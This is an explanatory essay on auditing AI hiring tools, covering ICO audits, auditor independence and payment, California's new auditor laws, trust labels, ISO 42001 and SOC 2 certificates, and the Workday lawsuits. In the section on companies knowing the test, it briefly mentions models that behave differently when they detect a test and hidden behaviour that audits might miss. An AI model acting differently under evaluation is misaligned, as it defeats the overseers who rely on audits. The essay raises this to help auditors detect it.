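The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs, or assessed people through games and interviews. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) presents the results without naming the companies. The audits left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, so they are weak evidence about products built on today's language models.

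The ICO's staff interviewed employees and reviewed policies, design documents and other evidence such as system specifications. They examined the same areas at each company, including data collection, bias, transparency and security. The published method does not mention running the tools, so the ICO seems to have relied on the companies' own test results.

The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

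Most vendors had tested their tools for accuracy and repeated the tests after launch. One vendor had not formally assessed accuracy before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because recruiters received only indicative grades and could correct them, but said this standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions alone.

Many vendors also compared selection rates and used the American four-fifths rule as a minimum. Others only removed demographic details and likely proxies from the applications, which is a weaker safeguard.

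Several vendors guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to monitor bias. The vendors generally couldn't show that their guesses were reliable. The ICO concluded that such guesses are too inaccurate to monitor bias and do not comply with the law. It suggested an optional survey after the recruitment process instead.

The auditors also found problems that a bias audit would not cover. Some vendors had copied millions of people's profiles from job sites and social media into databases, usually without those people's knowledge. One claimed to delete profiles after a year, but restarted the one-year period whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's.

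It is less clear how much the companies changed. The ICO (2024) announced that it had followed up and confirmed that "its recommended actions were implemented". In its report, it claims only that it followed up with certain companies where serious problems remained and confirmed that they had done work towards implementing the recommendations. The report's claim is safer to rely on, because the announcement itself quotes one company that was still "actively working" on its changes.

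### Should regulators do their own audits?

In one case, the ICO examined a recruitment tool that a paid outside auditor had already tested for bias. The tool searched a large database for suitable candidates. The vendor had not tested it for bias itself, and the auditor had looked for adverse impact using only artificial data made for the purpose. The ICO found that the vendor was guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity and letting recruiters filter by these guesses. A recruiter could therefore exclude every woman from a search, even if the test on artificial data had shown no adverse impact.

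A regulator can choose its own questions, and a company can't replace the regulator after a bad result. The ICO also asked each company the same questions, so it could tell which faults were common, which is hard to learn from confidential reports by different firms. However, one case isn't enough to conclude that regulators are generally better auditors, and the outside organisation may have done exactly what the vendor asked.

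A regulator's audits have weaknesses too. The ICO pays for them from its own budget, so it can examine only a few companies. These recruitment audits were voluntary, so vendors with the most to hide had good reason to refuse. The ICO can compel a company to undergo an audit, but companies may be less open with a regulator that can also penalise them. Its findings describe the vendors only at the time of the audit, and because it didn't name them, an employer can't tell whether its own vendor was one of those that kept data indefinitely.

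The Digital Services Act avoids several of these problems by making companies pay for their own audits. Every large platform is audited every year, and the public can read a report that names the platform. But the regulator depends on an auditor that the platform chose and may want to hire again. The UK government also intends to rely partly on private firms, and plans to develop AI auditing as a profession.

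The Digital Omnibus combines the two approaches for a small group of systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. When one of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body does it poorly. The company pays the notified body directly but does not choose it, so the assessor has less reason to please the company. The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors to help it monitor these systems. It could supervise a hiring tool that a developer built on its own model, but the developer would still carry out the conformity assessment itself.

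## Who checks the auditors?

A company that wants an AI audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee, decides what the auditor can examine and controls who reads the report. An auditor who hopes for more work from that company has a reason to be lenient. The company can also mislead an honest auditor by handing over only favourable records, and it can describe the findings as broader than they are.

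### Does it matter who pays?

Some of the best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year. The state already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But many audits cost less than the pollution measurements alone should have, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

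The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the auditor's measurements without warning. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of this.
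- In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the improvement.

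Because the researchers made all four changes together, they couldn't tell whether a central pool would have worked without the repeat measurements. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney readings, because two auditors could reasonably choose different measures of bias. A second firm could still repeat one in five bias audits with the same data and method, adding at most about a fifth to the total cost.

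Some companies have tried smaller fixes. For example, pymetrics paid for its audit before receiving any findings, but it had still chosen the auditors.

### HireVue's description of its audit

HireVue's control over publicity about its audit caused a dispute in January 2021. The company, which sells software for assessing job applicants through video interviews, had faced years of criticism for analysing applicants' faces. It announced that it was dropping visual analysis and released an audit by ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

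But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. Someone who read just the quotation could easily have assumed that ORCAA had examined everything HireVue sold.

Critics objected to how HireVue used the audit. Alex Engler wrote in a Fast Company article that the audit "supposedly exonerated" the company's algorithms. Low (2021) reposted the article in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* and added that bias is especially hard to prove or rule out when neither the company nor the auditor will reveal the assumptions behind the work. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether audits reduce bias or are just good publicity.

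HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the company wanted to ease people's concerns and be "very transparent", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The company had sought outside evaluations of validity as well as bias. Parker also told Fortune that HireVue discarded datasets that led to different outcomes by race, gender or age (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021).

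HireVue deserves some credit for offering the report for download, since many vendors publish nothing. Anyone who opened it could see the scope and the problems HireVue was addressing. But most people who hear about an audit never open the report. ORCAA's conclusion could be correct for campus hires without providing any evidence about a test for experienced managers. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), also announced plans for more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", wording that assumes a favourable result.

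Auditors could prevent much of this confusion with contracts that require clients to state the audit's scope whenever they quote its conclusion, and that let auditors publicly correct misleading descriptions. Anthropic proposed something similar for frontier developers in 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the proposal would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

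### What access lets an auditor establish

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the company lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this could reveal about a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Whether adding a career break lowers the score |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate workings, such as a model's written reasoning | Clues about why the score fell |
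| White-box | The model's full design, weights and internal activity | Which internal features affect the score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and company documents | How the vendor built the tool and what its own tests found |

Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists. If 200 applications each lose ten points when the auditor adds a career break, the vendor can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the auditor never saw the code. The auditor can also estimate how often the fault occurs among applications like those in the test.

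Black-box testing can show that a tool has a fault, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool has none, because the auditor learns only about the inputs they try. Suppose the tool deducts 20 points from anyone who attended one particular college. An auditor could submit thousands of applications without listing that college on any of them. If the tool used a simple points system, an auditor with white-box access would find the deduction by reading the formula. If the tool used a language model, the auditor could study its internal activity or train it further to bring out hidden behaviour, but might still miss the problem, because nobody can read a rule directly from billions of weights.

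An auditor can learn things from a vendor's records that testing can't reveal, such as whether the vendor tested eight versions for bias and showed customers only the best result. But records can be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor should compare them with tests and interviews.

In January 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but a few had more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This arrangement is a useful compromise when a company has good reasons not to publish everything.

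Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or personal data. To reduce this risk, auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an auditor run tests while both sides keep their material secret from each other, though only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

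### When the company knows the test

A company that knows the test questions in advance can prepare its system for them without improving it elsewhere. Suppose the supermarket's scoring tool normally agrees with experienced recruiters on 80% of applications, and an auditor tests it on 500. If the vendor has trained the tool on 200 of them and it gets all of those right, it will probably get about 240 of the other 300 right. Its measured accuracy will then be about 440 out of 500, or 88%. This can also happen by accident if the test data is public and ends up in the training data.

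Auditors can reduce this problem by writing new test cases and keeping them secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. The auditor can also plant distinctive text in the test data. If a later model recognises that text, the company probably trained it on the test data.

A company could also give the auditor a better-behaved version of its model than the one it sells. To check for this, the auditor can send the same inputs to both versions and compare the patterns in their answers. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the test cases should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

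Auditors should choose which records to examine, too. Suppose the vendor has altered 5% of the application records it provides. If the auditor picks 60 at random and checks each against the supermarket's originals, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Sampling from the vendor's list doesn't work if the vendor has first deleted the awkward applications. The auditor should therefore compare the list's total with an independent count, such as the number of applications the supermarket received.

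When tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair. One solution is for the auditor to record the method and pass mark with a third party before testing begins. Another auditor could then check that neither changed after the results came in.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

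The final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether the supermarket has procedures to keep its hiring data for four years, as California requires, would probably have to register. It is less clear whether someone would have to register if they only ran the tool on sample applications and compared the scores of men and women. An earlier version of the companion law, SB 813, covered audits of whether the system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but legislators replaced that wording with the definition based on internal controls.

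To register, auditors must describe their services, qualifications and methods, but they don't have to pass an exam. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Customers will be able to find out who an auditor is and what standards it claims to follow, but they will still have to judge the quality of its work themselves.

The independence rules are more demanding:

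- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
- It can't audit a system or process that it played a material part in designing, building or running for the client.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while they work on the audit.
- A firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client and had material responsibility for the matter under audit.

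These rules leave the client free to choose and pay its auditor. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that ban, so an auditor could join the client soon after signing a favourable report, provided the job talks started after the audit ended.

The law also requires the auditor to recommend remedies where appropriate. A firm like Holistic AI could therefore still suggest how to fix a tool and then audit the result, but it couldn't audit a replacement it had built itself.

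The audit report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This would help a reader spot an audit that relied on the vendor's own spreadsheet. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could still examine them later.

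Whistleblower protections cover the auditor's employees. Suppose a manager at an audit firm tells an analyst to leave a low impact ratio out of a report. If the analyst has reasonable cause to believe this breaks the law, they can report it to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the register's website. The firm can't punish the analyst for reporting it or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. This law doesn't protect an employee of the auditee who knows that the vendor falsified its records.

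Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on independence and reports, which spares them from following two overlapping sets of rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, and it will need people who understand AI testing to do this well. The state agency in charge of the register handles complaints against other auditors. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem.

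BABL AI supported an earlier version of the bill, and its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified at a hearing. Established audit firms have a commercial interest in rules that make customers trust audits. This interest doesn't make the rules wrong, especially since registration alone should not keep many competitors out.

### Should certification protect a company in court?

California's other new law, SB 813, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations can apply and what criteria they must meet. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for approving the first organisation.

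The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has skilled staff and can reach conclusions that the client doesn't control. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Companies do not have to hire one of these auditors.

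Early versions of the bill would have given companies a strong reason to do so. At first, certification would have been a defence to liability when an AI system injured someone or damaged property. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. To win, an injured person would have needed enough evidence to overcome that presumption. Legislators removed the presumption too, and under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

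Supporters of legal protection argue that few developers will volunteer for a demanding inspection unless they get something in return. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more generally that a credible audit can document reasonable care before anyone is harmed, so a company doesn't have to wait for a court to decide what it should have done. A clear legal benefit could also help small developers that can't afford years of litigation.

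But the certifiers would have been private organisations, and if developers could choose among them, the most lenient might have attracted the most clients. An injured person would also have struggled to challenge a certificate without access to the evidence behind it. The final version seems better for now, since it lets a court give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. The state could reconsider the presumption if certified systems prove less harmful.

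In July 2026 the bill still proposed a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the commission because a permanent body could update standards faster than the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicts with separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut. The final law dropped the commission and required the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

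In an earlier letter opposing AB 1405, both trade groups had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common standards or professional oversight. The complaint was largely fair, but it is a stronger reason to regulate auditors than to leave them unregulated.

A draft bill in Congress would go further than California. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations and review their findings, and large frontier developers would have to hire one of them twice a year.

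### Standards for certifiers and a profession for auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent and impartial. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still covers only processes, not the AI tool itself.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap has the broader aim of developing AI assurance into a recognised profession. A professional body can set entry requirements and expel members who sign misleading reports. An auditor who could lose their career has more reason to resist a client's pressure than one who risks only a contract. But a profession needs agreed methods before it can discipline people for ignoring them, and AI auditors still disagree about basic terms.

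### Assurance levels for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for companies that train frontier models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
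| 2 | Several months or more | Grey-box access, extensive documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

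The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When it appeared in January 2026, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. A vendor of hiring tools would not normally pay such sums, but its auditor could likewise state what the audit would have missed. A bias audit might say, "We did not check whether the vendor removed any applications from the data."

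The paper also proposes strict independence rules. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, and other members of the team should disclose theirs. Firms should keep audits separate from consulting, publish their financial ties and avoid depending too heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to keep each one below 15%. An auditor of hiring tools might find that many, but one that specialises in frontier developers could struggle because there are so few of them.

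At level 3 and above, someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit. Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could collect a levy from the whole industry. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not choose between the options because there is little evidence about which works best. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, though the paper's stricter rules would also constrain some of them.

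### What financial auditing got wrong

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that strangers use, but also that this can fail badly. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could lose both fees if it upset Enron, and its auditors sometimes had to judge work that its consultants had helped design.

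The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and too much box-ticking. Auditors can also still miss a huge fraud, as they did at the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020.

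*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar inspection board for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a board could rerun a sample of bias audits, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. This would be more useful than a register alone, because inspectors could find bad work even when nobody complained.

AI auditors have a harder job than financial auditors in some ways. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has in its account, and accounting rules determine how to report it. An AI auditor often has no independent source to confirm the vendor's test results and no agreed measure of fairness. The system may also change soon after the audit.

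People affected by an audited AI system have less recourse than investors in an audited public company. Investors can read the company's audit report, sell their shares if they distrust it and sometimes sue if it was misleading. A job applicant usually can't see the audit of the tool that rejected them, and may not know that the employer used a tool.

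## Does an audit give customers good reason to trust a system?

An audit can make people trust a system more without giving them good reason to. Thousands of applicants might trust a badly tested tool because it carries an audit label, while even a careful audit won't increase trust if nobody hears about it.

### Do audits make people more trusting?

Most research concerns labels, because few members of the public read audit reports. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then saw a real label that companies earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

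| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

People still trusted a labelled system for high-stakes uses less than an unlabelled one for low-stakes uses. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected.

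De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked 128 people to imagine applying for a job through a fictional AI system and showed a label to only some of them. Those who saw the label rated the system's competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

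The third experiment involved 846 people, most of them in the UK. Those who saw a system with a label rated its competence at 5.06 on average, and those who saw the same system without one rated it at 4.27. The researchers had told the second group that the system had not received a label, which may have lowered its ratings and widened the gap. Everyone also rated another system, which had no label. It averaged 3.92 among people who had seen a label on the first system and 4.21 among the rest. A small vendor that has a good tool but can't afford an audit could therefore lose customers because of labels.

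A vendor that expects a low trustworthiness rating may do better to avoid assessment. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Better ratings raised participants' trust and the price they thought a product was worth, but they judged unlabelled products much like those rated medium.

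Who issues a seal can matter too, since a seal tends to work better on people who trust the issuer. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who should issue AI labels. One wanted a central body to do it so that companies couldn't invent their own labels, while another cared only that the result was correct.

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a good audit from a bad one. De Almeida and colleagues designed their own label for the fictional MyJob, which no auditor had examined, and people still trusted it more with the label. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey about trust marks in general, reports that one in three people were fooled by marks the company had made up. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks.

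People may also misunderstand a real label. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the label they studied, and only two interpreted "fair user interaction" in line with its criteria. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the study's survey, 81% of respondents preferred AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

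### Applicants and business buyers

These experiments asked members of the public how willing they would be to use a system, but job applicants seldom have that choice because the employer picks the tool. An applicant who distrusts it can look for another job, ask for a person to review the application, or complain. A business buyer can demand evidence, test the tool, and refuse to sign the contract. The experiments are weak evidence about such buyers, who have more time and more to lose from a bad purchase.

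According to Dunham, most companies that screen applicants with AI ask the vendor whether anyone has audited the tool, get a report that says it passed, and ask for nothing more. More careful buyers also ask for a security report, a certificate for AI management and the bias results themselves.

A pass is good evidence only if the audit would probably have failed a faulty tool. Suppose that 30 of 100 hiring tools are faulty, meaning that they disadvantage some group. A strict audit passes 66 of the 70 sound tools and six of the faulty ones, so about 8% of the tools that pass are faulty. A weak audit passes the same 66 sound tools and 27 of the faulty ones, so about 29% of the tools that pass are faulty. A buyer who relies on the weak audit learns almost nothing, because 30% of all the tools are faulty. Nobody knows the real figures for hiring tools, but a buyer can ask an auditor how often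 tools fail its audits and what results would have made this tool fail.

The law firm Fisher Phillips suggests other questions for employers choosing an auditor, including how the auditor handles small samples, whether it tests for every legally protected characteristic or only those covered by laws like New York City's, and how long it keeps applicants' data. The firm warns that a poor audit could do more harm than good.

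### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, a company first decides which products, offices and activities to include. It must then adopt an AI policy, give people responsibility for carrying it out, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and check regularly whether its procedures work. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and reporting problems. The company writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses and justifies any it leaves out.

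A certification body then audits the company in two stages. It first reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. It then interviews staff and samples records to check whether they follow the procedures. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter audit and does a fuller one before renewal. If the vendor of the supermarket's scoring tool gets its certificate in March 2026, it should expect visits by March 2027 and in 2028, and must renew by March 2029.

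Certificate holders include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon's first certificate, in 2024, covered particular services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate covers the product it wants. For example, a vendor's certificate may not cover a scoring tool that came from a company the vendor bought last year.

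Even a certificate that covers the tool gives a buyer little information about its bias or leakage, because the standard sets no minimum impact ratio and no limit on how many training records an attacker may identify. The vendor could follow a good complaints procedure every time and still sell a model that reveals old applicants' addresses. The certificate is some evidence that the vendor would notice such a problem and know whose job it is to fix it, which matters to a buyer who expects to use the tool for years. The buyer should ask for the statement of applicability and the results of the vendor's own tests, and check that a recognised body has accredited the certifier.

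### How SOC 2 reports differ

Buyers of business software often ask the seller for an accountant's SOC 2 report, which comes in two types. For a type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the seller's controls over security and related matters were suitably designed on one date. For a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months.

Suppose the vendor has a rule to close former employees' accounts within a day. A type 1 report dated 30 June could confirm that the rule existed and made sense. For a type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant might check 25 people who left and find that three of them could still open applicants' files a week after leaving. The report would list those three cases.

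| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 type 1 | SOC 2 type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the company manages AI | Design of security and related controls | Design of those controls and whether they worked |
| Time covered | Three years, with yearly checks | One date | A period, often three to 12 months |
| What the buyer usually gets | A short certificate | A confidential report | A confidential report with test results |
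| Does it require a test of the model for bias? | No | No | No |

Fisher Phillips calls SOC 2 and the security certificate ISO 27001 a "snapshot in time" and notes that their scope may be limited. That description doesn't quite fit SOC 2 type 2 reports, which cover a period of months, but even these don't cover anything that happens after the period ends.

A certifier can also fail to do the checks it promises. TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying their privacy practices and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors to those websites would have had no way of knowing that a check had been skipped.

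### Who is liable when an audited tool discriminates?

The employer, the vendor or both may be liable. In the leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a black job applicant named Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its products. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The ruling lets applicants sue the vendor, but it does not release the employers from liability.

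In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim against Workday for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). By September the applicants were also seeking a class action (BIN 1230, 2026, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*).

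On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject the class action and break up the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it only sells software and did not make the hiring decisions in dispute. It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. It also says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

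The last argument shows that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether AI was involved. It does not show that the features made no difference, because both groups of employers could reject people even if one rejected older applicants more often. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

Workday's defence should concern its customers, because if a vendor argues that employers make the decisions, the employers will have to defend them. The supermarket can't rely on the vendor's clean audit to do this, because the results may pool many employers' applicants and the vendor may have tested a different cut-off from the one the supermarket uses. A court would want to know what happened to the people who applied to the supermarket.

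Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by arguing that they relied on automated technology, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

A bias audit also doesn't address other kinds of legal claim. Mills describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, which alleges that the vendor profiled and scored applicants without telling them enough about it. Eightfold could lose this case even if its impact ratios were perfect.

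The supermarket can ask the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if the tool leads to a lawsuit. It should check whether the contract caps the amount and whether the promise still applies if the supermarket sets its own minimum score.

### Does an audit reduce legal risk?

Fisher Phillips argues that skipping an audit can create legal risk, because applicants' lawyers may present it as negligence or disregard for a known danger. But if an audit finds a problem, those lawyers can use the audit as evidence.

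A ruling in the Workday case shows how a company can keep its findings secret. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were meant for legal advice, not business, and that Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a fact sheet about its AI, but the judge held that this did not waive the data's legal protection. Maatman and colleagues, themselves lawyers, advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing.

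A vendor can truthfully advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from everyone, including the people suing it. A vendor's claim that it tests for bias is therefore a poor reason for customers to trust its tool.

Secrecy gives employers only limited protection. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Customers own that data under Workday's contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the applicants' lawyers have to seek it from the employers. If they get it, they can calculate impact ratios even for an employer that never commissioned an audit. Workday did have to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

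A company that keeps an audit secret usually can't use it as a defence. For example, an employer that wants a California court to give it credit for a good audit result would probably have to disclose that result.

The lawyers' advice to audit seems right for employers willing to act on the findings. Suppose three supermarkets each have a ratio of 0.70 because their tool deducts points for career breaks. The first never tests the tool and harms applicants for five years. The second finds the problem in the first year and removes the deduction, so it faces fewer claims and can show that it responded. The third finds the problem and does nothing, which gives the applicants' lawyers proof that it knew. It would have been legally safer without the audit, though its applicants would have been no better off. Nobody has compared how often audited and unaudited employers are sued or how much they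 pay, so the size of any legal benefit is unknown.

Insurers could provide better evidence that audits reduce risk by charging audited companies less, but there is little public evidence that they do this for hiring tools. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents also sells insurance for them, so it has a reason to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Insurers have few finished lawsuits over hiring tools from which to estimate the risk. The savings could also be small. If an audit cut the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 2% to 1.5%, the expected saving would be $10,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of the audit.

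### How to read a one-page audit summary

Suppose it is December 2026, and a vendor sends the supermarket this summary of its latest bias audit.

| Item | Entry in the summary | What the supermarket should ask |
|---|---|---|
| System | Applicant scorer, version 3.2 | Would we get this version? |
| Data | 48,000 applications to 14 employers, January to December 2025 | Were any of the employers supermarkets? |
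| Jobs | "Retail and office roles", combined | What are the results for cashiers? |
| Groups | Sex and race separately; race unknown for 31% of applicants | How many people of unknown race did the tool select, and what are the ratios for black women? |
| Measure | Share of each group scoring above the median | What are the ratios at our minimum score of 70? |
| Result | Lowest impact ratio 0.86, for black applicants | How many people were in each group, and how uncertain is the ratio? |
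| Access | Spreadsheet from the vendor | Did the auditor check it against employers' records? |
| Date | 12 February 2026 | What has changed since then? |
| Conclusion | "No evidence of adverse impact" | What result would have led to a different conclusion? |

The summary shows only that, according to the vendor's records, black applicants scored above the median at 86% of the rate of the most selected group. That figure covers applicants to 14 employers in 2025 whose race was known. The summary provides no evidence about age, disability, robustness or privacy, or about whether high scorers make good cashiers.

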